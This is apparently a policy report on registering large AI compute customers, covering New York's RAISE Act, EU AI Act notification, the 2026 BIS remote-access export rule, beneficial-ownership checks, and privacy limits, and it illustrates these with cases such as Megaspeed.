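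The registration form, called a disclosure statement, gives the company's identity, its contact details and, if it is privately or closely held, its owners, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. A large developer must file it before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, and must pay a share of the scheme's running costs. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially.

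An official could learn from these statements who owns a developer, but not how many chips it is renting or when its next run will start. New York will need other filings to find out what the companies on its register are doing, and some of those could be quite informative. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, for example, large developers must send the state a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including models they never release.

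The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new body in the state's Department of Financial Services, runs the scheme. It opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026 (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026), giving companies about seven weeks to register.

The Act's best-known penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, apply to violations such as not producing a required document, making certain misleading statements, not reporting an incident or breaking the company's own published safety rules. National Law Review distinguishes these from a penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, for certain failures to file the disclosure statement and for false information in it. News coverage has tended not to separate the two kinds of penalty. The Paypers' *New York RAISE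 Act* (2026) reports that the state can act against companies that don't register, but that a spokesperson declined to explain how.

A company that ignored the register for all of 2027 would owe $365,000 at $1,000 a day, less than a quarter of the cost of one day of a 10²⁶ FLOP run on rented H100s. The fine may still be enough to get companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to register, because the form requires hardly any secret information and their absence would be obvious. It would be much less effective with a trading firm that trains a large model for its own use and has never announced it.

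New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. Both should help officials check what registered companies report, but officials would need other evidence to find an unregistered company. Cloud providers have that evidence, but the Act's registration duty doesn't extend to them.

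California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires similar safety documents and incident reports but has no register like New York's. A comparable Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits.

### Notifying the European Commission

The EU's AI Act places its notification duty on the model's developer, not the cloud company, because it uses "provider" to mean a company that develops a model and puts it on the European market. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches that level or it "becomes known" that it will.

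The second condition can make the notification due much earlier. At 40% utilisation, the Portuguese company's chips would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on about day 72 of a 90-day run. With two weeks from then to file, the notification could arrive on day 86, when the model was almost finished. But the company knows from its plan, before it starts, that the run will pass the threshold. The Act's preamble notes that developers have to allocate compute in advance, so they can tell before training ends whether they will reach the threshold. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 therefore tell developers to estimate the total before the main training run begins.

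This makes the European duty the closest of the three to a register of training runs. It still differs from registration at intake because the developer can start the run before notifying anyone, and the cloud provider doesn't need to see proof of notification. A developer that deliberately underestimates its compute can also delay or avoid notification until somebody checks.

The Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk without a notification, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. A developer that has notified the Commission can argue that its model does not pose such a risk despite its size, and the Commission can reject the argument. Neither power lets the Commission approve or refuse a training run in advance.

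The fine is also large enough to matter to a small developer. The Portuguese company in the earlier example expected registration to cost it €2 million and earn it €500,000 in goodwill. With a maximum fine of €15 million, it would do better to notify if it thought the chance of detection was above 10%. Detection should be easier than in New York's case of the secretive trading firm, because the duty covers models on the market. Officials would know that the model existed and would only have to find out how much compute went into it.

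The Act may not cover a model that never goes on the market. Its preamble suggests that the definition excludes a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. New York's quarterly summaries cover internal use, so New York goes further than the EU here, but only for developers that meet its revenue requirement and a compute threshold ten times the EU's.

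The duty to notify began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It is unclear how many developers have notified the Commission, or whether it has penalised any for failing to. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a short list before then would not prove that developers were breaking the law. After that date, the Commission could compare its notifications with an outside database of large models to estimate how many were missing.

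### The November 2026 export rule, step by step

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of chip importers as data centres opened there to rent Chinese companies the chips they couldn't buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which it published in the Federal Register on 19 November 2026. The rule took effect that day, and companies must comply while BIS collects public comments until 19 January 2027.

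The main provision is a new section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. Suppose a data centre in Norway orders 2,000 H100s from an American supplier.

The supplier must first find out whom the data centre will serve. The rule covers companies that are headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company incorporated in Singapore is covered if its ultimate parent is headquartered in Shanghai.

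The supplier then has to work out how much compute those companies will get. It needs a licence if it knows that the data centre provides or will provide them with more than 12 million aggregate TPP, or about 758 H100s. The total includes compute from linked data centres. If the Norwegian data centre supplied a Chinese company with 400 H100s and a linked site in Sweden supplied the same company with another 400, the total would be 12.7 million TPP and the supplier would need a licence.

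Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule does not settle whether a data centre must add separate restricted customers together, such as two unrelated Chinese companies that rent 400 H100s each. If it must, an operator could exceed the threshold by accepting a small, ordinary customer. If not, a large Chinese developer could try to stay under the threshold by renting through several companies that appear independent.

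BIS explains in the preamble that the rule can also apply when the data centre's customer comes from an unrestricted country but trains models for a company from a restricted one, takes part in training them or provides models to it. The Norwegian data centre might therefore need to ask a German customer who its own customers are. Existing contracts may not give it a right to an answer, so Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises that operators may have to amend their contracts.

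All of this depends on what the supplier knows, and the new rule also requires the supplier to obtain enough information about how the data centre screens its customers, including whether it checks for direct or indirect ownership or control from restricted countries. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier must then resolve the doubt, get a licence or cancel the sale.

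This presumption is the most useful part of the rule for a registration scheme to copy. Under ordinary reporting rules, a company can benefit from keeping poor records, because it can't report what it never found out. Under this rule, a data centre that doesn't know its customers may be unable to buy chips. The supplier must also keep records of the checks, as National Law Review notes, but BIS doesn't routinely receive them.

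The duty continues after delivery. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer within the country, even if the chips stay in the same rack. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a supplier that needed no licence must warn the buyer about this rule, and that whoever later puts the chips to the prohibited use must get the licence. If the Norwegian data centre had no Chinese customers when it bought its chips but later agreed to rent 800 of them to a Chinese customer, it would need a licence before starting the service.

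For that one contract, the procedure would be stricter than registration at intake, because BIS would learn the customer's identity before the service began and could refuse permission after considering the application on its merits.

Data centres that already supplied a "significant volume" of compute to restricted companies before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. A pending application isn't enough. The rule doesn't define "significant volume" for this purpose, but WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million TPP threshold. Operators that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions", which could be worse than a fine for a company that regularly needs new chips.

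### Customers the export rule does not record

The licence applications will give BIS a partial list of data centres that serve companies from restricted countries, but not a register of large customers. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s stays below the threshold, and the Portuguese company could rent 70,000 without the provider having to apply, provided it had no tie to a restricted country. Size alone doesn't put OpenAI or Anthropic on the list either.

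The rule also appears to leave out chips that stay in the United States. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and BIS describes its targets as overseas data centres. A data centre in Texas that rented American-made servers to a Chinese company would seem to fall outside section 744.24, although other restrictions might apply. The 2024 proposal would have covered that rental, because it concerned foreign customers of American cloud companies wherever the chips were.

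Another part of the new rule comes closer to routine reporting. BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Shipments to recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports them every month. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says the reports cover the items, their total processing performance (TPP), the parties and the destination.

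These reports don't depend on suspicion about the recipient. They will probably show BIS, for example, how many chips an American cloud company has installed in Malaysia. But they identify the company that receives the hardware, and a cloud company may rent it to hundreds of others.

The US government also requires customer checks as a condition of selling certain advanced chips to China. The Trump administration approved these sales in December 2025, and BIS set out the licence conditions in the Federal Register in January 2026. The recipient must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The conditions do not require the recipient to file a customer list, and American officials may find it hard to inspect how well a Chinese data centre vets its customers.

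### The dispute over BIS's authority

For most of cloud computing's history, BIS held that renting out computing power was not an export. It gave this advice in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014. Its reasoning, as quoted by WilmerHale, was that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

BIS has not openly abandoned that reasoning. The new rule formally controls the hardware, by requiring a licence to send chips to a data centre that will use them in a certain way. This is fairly conventional for a new shipment, since export law often forbids selling an ordinary product for a dangerous use. The argument is weaker for chips that have been running in the same building for two years. BIS's regulations do define a transfer to include a change in the use or user of an item, but here the only change is the customer of a service that BIS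 used to say it didn't regulate.

BIS's past support for the Remote Access Security Act gives its critics another argument. The bill, which has not passed, would let BIS restrict foreign adversaries' use of AI chips through cloud services, and WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the new law. This is awkward for BIS but not conclusive, because an agency that believes it already has a power may still want Congress to confirm it, if only to avoid years of litigation.

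The agency's claims about what its earlier rules prohibited are more controversial. In October 2023, BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. It now maintains that this rule already prohibited sending chips to a data centre that would rent them to such a company. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* ridicules the idea that the ban had existed all along without anyone noticing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable".

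BIS has a stronger case for some earlier deployments than for others. It points to an existing rule that, in its view, applies when a restricted company buys the chips or is the main remote user, with more than half of a data centre's total compute. In guidance reported in June 2026, it confirmed that companies headquartered in China need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that this requirement is older than the Diffusion Rule, so BIS's decision not to enforce that rule did not suspend it. The guidance leaves it unclear whether the requirement applied to a data centre that owned its chips and rented a tenth of them to a Chinese company.

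This dispute could make the new licence applications less complete. An operator that applies by 17 February has to reveal that it already serves restricted companies, and BIS says that companies in breach of the earlier requirement should report themselves. Some operators may fear that an application will be used as evidence against them, which would give them the same reason to stay silent as the chemical companies that had failed to file legally required notices and were invited to join EPA's nanomaterials programme. A promise not to penalise past rentals disclosed in an application would probably encourage more operators to come forward, though it would also excuse any rentals that were plainly illegal.

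The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale read this unusual statement as a sign that departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule. Companies may challenge the rule, or a later administration may withdraw it, as this one withdrew the Diffusion Rule.

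Even if BIS won completely in court, the United States would not have a general register of compute customers. Export law gives the agency power over goods and technology that go to foreigners or are used abroad, and an American developer does not export anything by renting chips in Texas to train a model. Requiring domestic customers to register would need a different legal basis, most likely a new act of Congress.

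### Federal bills and voluntary promises

Congress has focused more on where chips go than on who rents them. In 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved three bills on exports. The AI Overwatch Act would write export controls on advanced chips into statute, the Chip Security Act would direct BIS to require location tracking for exported chips, and the MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American controls on chip-making equipment. By October, senators had added versions of all three to their annual defence bill, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026).

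These provisions may not survive in the final defence bill, which both chambers have to agree on. If either that bill or the Remote Access Security Act has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to start again in the next one.

None of the three chip bills, as Mondaq describes them, would create a register of customers. Location tracking would help officials find chips smuggled from Malaysia to China, but it would give them no information about a customer in China who remotely used chips in Malaysia.

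The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to take part in a federal testing programme and supply information about their systems, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. This would be closer to licensing than to registration, because a developer could not release a model without complying. The bill also relies on developers to come forward, but its minimum daily fine is a thousand times New York's daily penalty, which would give them a much stronger reason to do so.

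The White House has preferred voluntary arrangements for American developers. Its executive order of 2 June 2026 took that approach and disclaimed any mandatory licensing, but the disclaimer doesn't by itself rule out compulsory registration.

In September, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The Associated Press reported that Trump described it as a way for the industry to "self-police". The accord is not legally enforceable. It concerns how the signatories govern themselves, so it would not help an official find a large customer that had not signed. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five largest owners of AI compute, did not sign.

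The administration therefore treats domestic and foreign users of the same chips very differently. It asks the largest American developers for voluntary commitments, but requires a foreign data centre to get a licence before renting 800 H100s to a Chinese company.

### China, Britain and other countries

China requires companies to register some AI services, but the requirement does not depend on how much compute they use. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion have had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of starting the service. Rules issued in 2023 extended this duty to generative AI services that could influence public opinion. The duty falls on the company that offers the service to the public, so a firm that trained a very large model for its own research would have nothing to file under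 these rules.

Chinese cloud companies also check customers' real identities, as the country's laws on internet services require for many kinds of account. China's published AI rules do not require them to routinely send records of large AI customers to an authority. But regulators can also instruct companies privately, so the published rules may not show everything companies have to report.

Britain has no equivalent of the EU requirement to report large AI models, but its Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018 require medium-sized and large cloud companies to register with the Information Commissioner. The EU keeps a similar register of cloud and data-centre companies under NIS2, its cybersecurity directive. Both registers list only providers, so an official could use them to find out which companies to question but not who their customers were.

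Malaysia may soon require more detail about the hardware. In November 2026, its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. This too would be a record of providers rather than customers, but it could help a customer register, because an authority that knew how many chips a building contained could check whether the customers on file accounted for all of them.

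None of the laws described here requires compute providers to register all large AI customers before serving them. The EU and New York have both made developers report themselves, but neither has placed a matching duty on the companies that rent them the chips. A government could still have imposed such a duty through a telecommunications licence, a national-security order or a contract for a subsidised data centre, where it would be much harder to find than in an AI law.

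## How checks on firms differ from checks on individuals

Suppose a private individual, instead of a company in Portugal, had ordered the 4,096 chips. The provider would ask for a passport or identity card, compare the photograph with the customer's face and confirm the address. This can take minutes, and if the document is genuine, the provider knows who its customer is. When a company places the order, the same check identifies only the person filling in the form. The provider still has to establish that the company exists, that this person is authorised to sign for it, and who owns and controls it.

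| | Individual | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Identity document | Proof of incorporation |
| Link between applicant and customer | Face matches the document | Signatory has authority to bind the company |
| Location | Home or business address | Principal place of business, headquarters and country of incorporation |
| Who is behind the order | Declaration that nobody else is | Owners, controllers and ultimate parent |
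| Likely deception | Stolen or borrowed identity | Front company, or misuse of a real company's name |

Proof of incorporation is weak evidence by itself, because in many countries anyone can download it from the company register. A fraudster could order chips using a real company's papers without its knowledge. The provider therefore needs evidence that the signatory has authority to act for the company, such as a board resolution, and should confirm that authority through contact details it found independently. The 2024 US proposal, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), required extra checks on signatories only when a provider couldn't otherwise verify a company or doubted its identity. Checking every time would be reasonable for orders worth millions.

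The November 2026 export rule depends on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, but a company's registered office may be just its accountant's address. A provider may therefore have to work out where the headquarters are from group accounts, shareholder lists and the customer's own answers.

Checking a firm also involves checking individuals, namely its directors, signatories and beneficial owners. Checking a company with three beneficial owners can therefore require more personal data than checking one person ordering the same chips. Unlike an individual, a company can also change owners the day after the provider approves it. The US proposal would have required customers to tell their provider when they added beneficial owners, and providers to repeat their checks periodically.

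### How a controller can stay below 25%

The proposal defines a beneficial owner as an individual who exercises "substantial control" over the customer, or who owns or controls at least 25% of it. Owners can use a chain of companies to get around the percentage test, though it looks like the more objective of the two.

Suppose a woman called Marta owns 51% of company A, which owns 51% of company B, which owns 51% of the Portuguese company. Her share of the Portuguese company's value is

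0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.133

or about 13%. A provider that multiplied the stakes in this way would leave her off the form. But if a simple majority decides votes at each company, Marta can choose A's board, which can choose B's, which can choose the Portuguese company's. She controls the customer completely. Lowering the limit to 10% wouldn't help much, because one more company in the chain would reduce her share to under 7%.

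The proposal's wording should cover her, since whoever controls B also controls B's 51% stake. But the provider would have to trace every link, and the definition doesn't explain how to count indirect holdings. The Treasury's rule on companies' reports of their own ownership is clearer. It counts stakes a person holds "directly or indirectly", according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Finalizes BOI Reporting Rule*.

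A controller can also divide the shares among several holders. Suppose five companies each own 20% of the Portuguese company, and Marta owns three of the five. No single shareholder reaches 25%, but she has 60%. The provider would discover this if it identified the owners of all five companies and added up each owner's stakes. If three friends held the shares for her under a private agreement, the provider could not discover her control this way.

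The test of substantial control sets no percentage threshold, so it could cover Marta in all these cases. The proposal doesn't define the phrase, but it could use the definition in the Treasury's 2022 reporting rule, which includes senior officers, anyone who can appoint or remove them, and anyone with substantial influence over important decisions. Even with a good definition, the provider may never learn of the private agreement, so it should have to record how it looked for controllers as well as whom it found.

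Checking a company against the Commerce Department's Entity List calls for a different ownership calculation. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) extended the list's restrictions to any company in which listed entities together own at least 50%. If three listed entities each owned 20% of a company, the restrictions would apply to it, although a search for individuals who own 25% might find nobody. BIS suspended this rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026. A thorough provider would make both calculations from the same ownership chart.

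### What a run costs and who can pay for it

Few individuals can afford a frontier training run, so the registration threshold largely determines whether a provider has to examine individuals at all.

GPU rental prices have risen during 2026. An H100 rented for just under $2 an hour in January and close to $3 in August, according to figures from Silicon Data, which tracks these prices, cited in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Later figures from another data company, Ornn, suggest that $3 is still a fair estimate. Citing Ornn, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports a rise of 35% since January, and *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports 54%. A chip that rented for $2 an hour in January would now rent for between $2.70 and $3.10.

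Prices also vary by place. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* listed prices of up to 15.1 yuan an hour, a little over $2, for the region in September. The table uses $3 an hour and assumes 40% utilisation.

| Training run | H100-hours | Rental cost | Chips needed for 90 days | Likely customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 70 million | $210 million | 32,500 | The largest developers |
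| 10²⁵ FLOP | 7 million | $21 million | 3,250 | Well-funded companies and public institutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 700,000 | $2.1 million | 325 | Start-ups and large research groups |
| 10²³ FLOP | 70,000 | $210,000 | 33 | Small start-ups, academics and a few individuals |
| 10²² FLOP | 7,000 | $21,000 | 3 | Many individuals |

The last column is a rough guess, but the costs leave little doubt about the extremes. A billionaire could pay $210 million for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but would almost certainly set up a company to do it. At the low end, a run costs $21,000, about the price of a modest car. A register that started there would include hobbyists, doctoral students and companies too small to have anyone responsible for compliance.

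Scarcity is an obstacle as well as money. Shanghai Metals Market described a customer who offered 100,000 yuan a month per server for a three-month rental in early September and couldn't find any available. Such shortages make it even less likely that a private individual could quietly obtain thousands of chips, but they do little to keep someone from renting three chips.

A threshold based on capacity can have a similar effect. Renting 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s, for a week would cost about $380,000. If customers below that capacity did not have to file anything, nearly all registrants would be organisations.

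### The record of banks and company registers

Checks on a firm can fail when it is set up, before a bank or cloud provider sees it as a customer. In *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as would-be customers and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 company formation firms in 182 countries. In 48% of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it did not ask for any identity documents. Firms in places known as tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States.

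The study is old, and it tested the firms that create companies, not the banks that serve them. It is still relevant to cloud providers because they would rely on the same companies' documents. A registration authority could run a similar test by sending providers fictitious orders with flawed ownership documents and counting how many they noticed. Measuring the failure rate this way would be better than assuming that a written procedure works.

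The United States tried to fill the gap with a national register of beneficial owners, but has largely abandoned it. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) reports that Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021. From January 2024, the Act required tens of millions of companies to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network who owned or controlled them. Court orders interrupted the scheme, and in March 2025 the Treasury stopped enforcing it against American companies and exempted them.

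On 11 August 2026, FinCEN made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete the information Americans had already reported. According to Mondaq, FinCEN's reasons included privacy, the burden on business and the availability of the information elsewhere. Some foreign companies that register to do business in an American state must still report their foreign owners, but a company formed in Delaware does not have to report its owners, even if they all live abroad.

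Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* reports that twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026. They argue that the Treasury has in effect rewritten the law, and that deleting the data would break rules on keeping federal records and could deprive investigators of evidence.

Banks must still identify the owners of corporate customers themselves. The National Law Review's *FinCEN Finalizes Corporate Transparency Act Rollback* (2026) predicts that they will rely on their own checks as the American data disappears. The Treasury has also relaxed the identification requirement. Since February 2026, a bank has had to identify a company's owners only when the company first opens an account there, when new facts cast doubt on earlier answers, or when the bank's own risk procedures require it, according to Morrison Foerster.

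The register would have been of limited use to cloud providers in any case. Companies reported their own owners, the Treasury did not verify the entries, and providers had no general right to consult them. But an authority that received a provider's filing could have compared it with the customer's own report. For American companies, there may now be no such report. Providers in Europe are better placed because Portugal and other EU countries keep registers of beneficial owners. These registers also depend heavily on what companies declare.

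### Megaspeed's owner and its former executive

In 2024, a supplier that checked the papers of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, would have found a properly registered business with a named owner. The US government put the company and its owner on the Entity List in November 2026.

To identify the beneficial owner of Megaspeed, a company that rents out Nvidia chips, a supplier would have had to find out who owned or controlled its parent company, Swiftdata, because a beneficial owner has to be a person. Company filings described in Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) show that Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024. Swiftdata, a Singapore company formed in October 2023, is its sole owner, and the same two Singapore citizens are the only listed officers of both companies.

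A Straits Times reporter visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026 and found that an interior design firm seemed to occupy it (*Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*). The firm's co-founder denied knowing Swiftdata or Megaspeed. Companies often register at addresses where they don't work, so this doesn't prove wrongdoing, but a visit would have given a supplier good reason to ask more questions about a customer with billions of dollars in chips.

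Accounts of who ran Megaspeed also conflict. Business Today's *Alibaba funding, Singapore base, $4 billion Nvidia chips* reports that corporate records list Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, as a director only from March to November 2023. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* reports that US officials say they interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. If the officials described her role correctly, she had substantial control of the company without being listed as an officer. dpa-AFX's *U.S. Blacklists Megaspeed In Nvidia Chip Probe* (2026) calls her the "controlling shareholder", but the filings name only Swiftdata as the owner.

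A lender can influence a company without owning shares in it. The Straits Times found that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had pledged computer equipment and other assets to Apex, a Singapore company that belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Culper Research, an investment firm that had bet on a fall in Nvidia's share price, alleged that Alibaba may have used Apex to finance billions of dollars of Megaspeed's chip purchases. The pledge is on record, but the alleged financing is unproven. Business Today notes that the available information does not show whether Alibaba had operational control. A 25% ownership test would not cover such a lender, but a test of substantial control might, depending on what the loan agreement allowed the lender to decide.

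In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal inquiry. On 23 November 2026, BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* names Swiftdata and Apex among them, so BIS restricted the lender as well as the registered owner.

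The official reason for the listing was a "significant risk" of diversion, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. That is an administrative judgement about what might happen, and it doesn't establish that Megaspeed broke the law. The two departments' joint statement on their investigation announced no charges, as Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. US officials also suspect Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that China calls this "groundless". The attorney general has said that investigators had not reached a conclusion on this, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

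Until the listing, anyone who screened Megaspeed against the Entity List would have found no match, though the investigation had been under way since 2024. Members of Congress criticised the Commerce Department for the delay, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia's decision to stop selling did not appear on any public list that other suppliers could check.

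Registration could have alerted an official earlier to the gap in Megaspeed's ownership records, though it could not have settled the dispute over who controlled the company. The form would need an "ultimate owner not verified" box that providers were allowed to tick. Otherwise a provider would be tempted to take the last company it could find and record it as the ultimate owner.

### Privacy and speech

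Probing questions are much harder to justify when the customer is one person training a small model at home. A list of people who rent AI chips could reveal that a journalist was analysing leaked documents or that a doctoral student was working on a politically sensitive topic. A later government could use the list for a new purpose, and a thief could steal it.

Americans could also object on free speech grounds. US courts protect anonymous speech, and a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment covers computer source code. Courts have not settled whether training a model counts as speech. A closer precedent may be *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities confidentially tell the state who their major donors were. The state had collected the names from every charity but rarely used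 them to start an investigation. A register of individuals' project descriptions would be open to the same argument if nobody read them.

That case concerned freedom of association, however, and renting chips is a commercial transaction. The government could also cite a federal appeals court's December 2025 ruling on the Corporate Transparency Act. Morrison Foerster reports that the court found no general conflict between the act and the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, though a request for Supreme Court review is pending. The act required information about companies, so the ruling offers less support for registering people who order in their own name.

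In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation protects living people, including the directors and owners a company names, but not companies themselves. It requires a legal basis for using personal data and limits how much an organisation collects and how long it keeps the data. A duty under EU or member-state law would provide that basis, but one under American law would not, because the regulation doesn't recognise foreign legal obligations for this purpose. Allison and Triolo thought the US proposal might give European privacy activists another reason to challenge the rules that let companies send personal data to the United States.

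European law would also affect who could read the register. In November 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that opening registers of beneficial owners to the general public was a disproportionate intrusion on privacy, but it did not object to access by the authorities. A compute register that kept individuals' names confidential would therefore be much easier to defend in court than a public one.

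A high threshold is the best answer to most of these objections, because customers below it file no records that the authority could misuse or lose. Allison and Triolo noted that US officials could defend the 2024 proposal by saying it would at first affect only a handful of foreign companies. That defence was fair for the reports on training runs but not for the identity checks, which covered foreign customers of every size. Egan and Heim argue that providers' existing usage data allows oversight without sacrificing privacy. Their argument is convincing for chip-hours but less so for passports and lists of shareholders.

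The register could also contain much less than the provider's file. An individual's entry might give a name, country, number of chips and rental dates, while the home address and identity document stayed with the provider. The US proposal would have used encryption or similar protection to limit access to provider records to people who needed them. But it set only a minimum period for keeping records, two years after a customer closed or last used the account, so providers could apparently keep them for longer. A law designed with individuals in mind would also set a deadline for deleting records.

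The authority might not need individuals' names. The provider could check an identity document and file a code in place of the name, and the authority could obtain the name later with a warrant. Every provider would have to produce the same code for the same person so that the authority could add up that person's orders across providers. Simply scrambling the passport number would not be safe, because a computer can try all billion nine-digit numbers in seconds. The code would have to depend on a secret key, which a separate body could hold. Running this system would take some effort, and at a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP there would be too few individuals to justify it.

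### Sole traders, universities, employees and new companies

Some customers, such as sole traders, don't fit either kind of check. A sole trader is legally the same person as the business, so there may be no certificate of incorporation or shareholders. The US proposal's definitions would apparently treat a sole trader as an individual. The provider should check the person's identity, and could ask for a tax or business number as evidence that the business is real. The entry would be personal data under European law, even if it contained only a trading name.

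Public universities have no shareholders, so no one meets the 25% test. The rector or governing board may have substantial control of the university without knowing anything about a particular training run. It would make sense for the university to register once as the customer and name a responsible researcher for each large project. Officials would then know whom to call, and the register would not need an entry for every student with access to the chips.

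Exempting universities altogether would be a mistake, because a university group above the threshold can train a large model just as a company can. Academic institutions in Switzerland developed Apertus on a public supercomputer, and the larger model's 6 million chip-hours would cost about $18 million at the current H100 rental price, far more than most start-ups can afford. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would exempt even this project, and one of 10²⁴ would still exempt the typical professor with a $210,000 grant. For groups above the threshold, filling in a short form would add little to the work.

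When employees use their employer's account, the employer is the customer. The provider can see which login placed an order and where it connected from, but it may not know whether a manager approved the work. Somebody in the finance department would notice a private project using 33,000 chips, but an employee could run one on 33 chips for weeks before anyone noticed the bill. The employer should keep a record of who started each large job and produce it if investigators ask. Listing employees in the government's register would expose many people to scrutiny for following their employer's instructions.

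A newly formed company has few records to check, and may be a front. TechRepublic's *China’s AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms* reports that executives of Sugon, a Chinese server maker, formed a new company called Nettrix after the United States restricted Sugon in 2019. Nettrix used Sugon's technology and inherited its customers, so the business continued under a new name until BIS listed Nettrix too. Checking the managers' previous jobs would probably have revealed the link to Sugon, though checking the company's age or its shareholders' names might not have.

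Many honest AI developers also start as new companies. Requiring customers to have existed for two years would protect established laboratories from competition and encourage fraudsters to buy dormant companies. The provider can instead give more weight to the founders and the source of the money. A start-up with $21 million to spend on chips has usually raised it from investors, who can confirm that they paid. If the investors are anonymous companies, the provider should record that.

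### Whether firms would order through individuals

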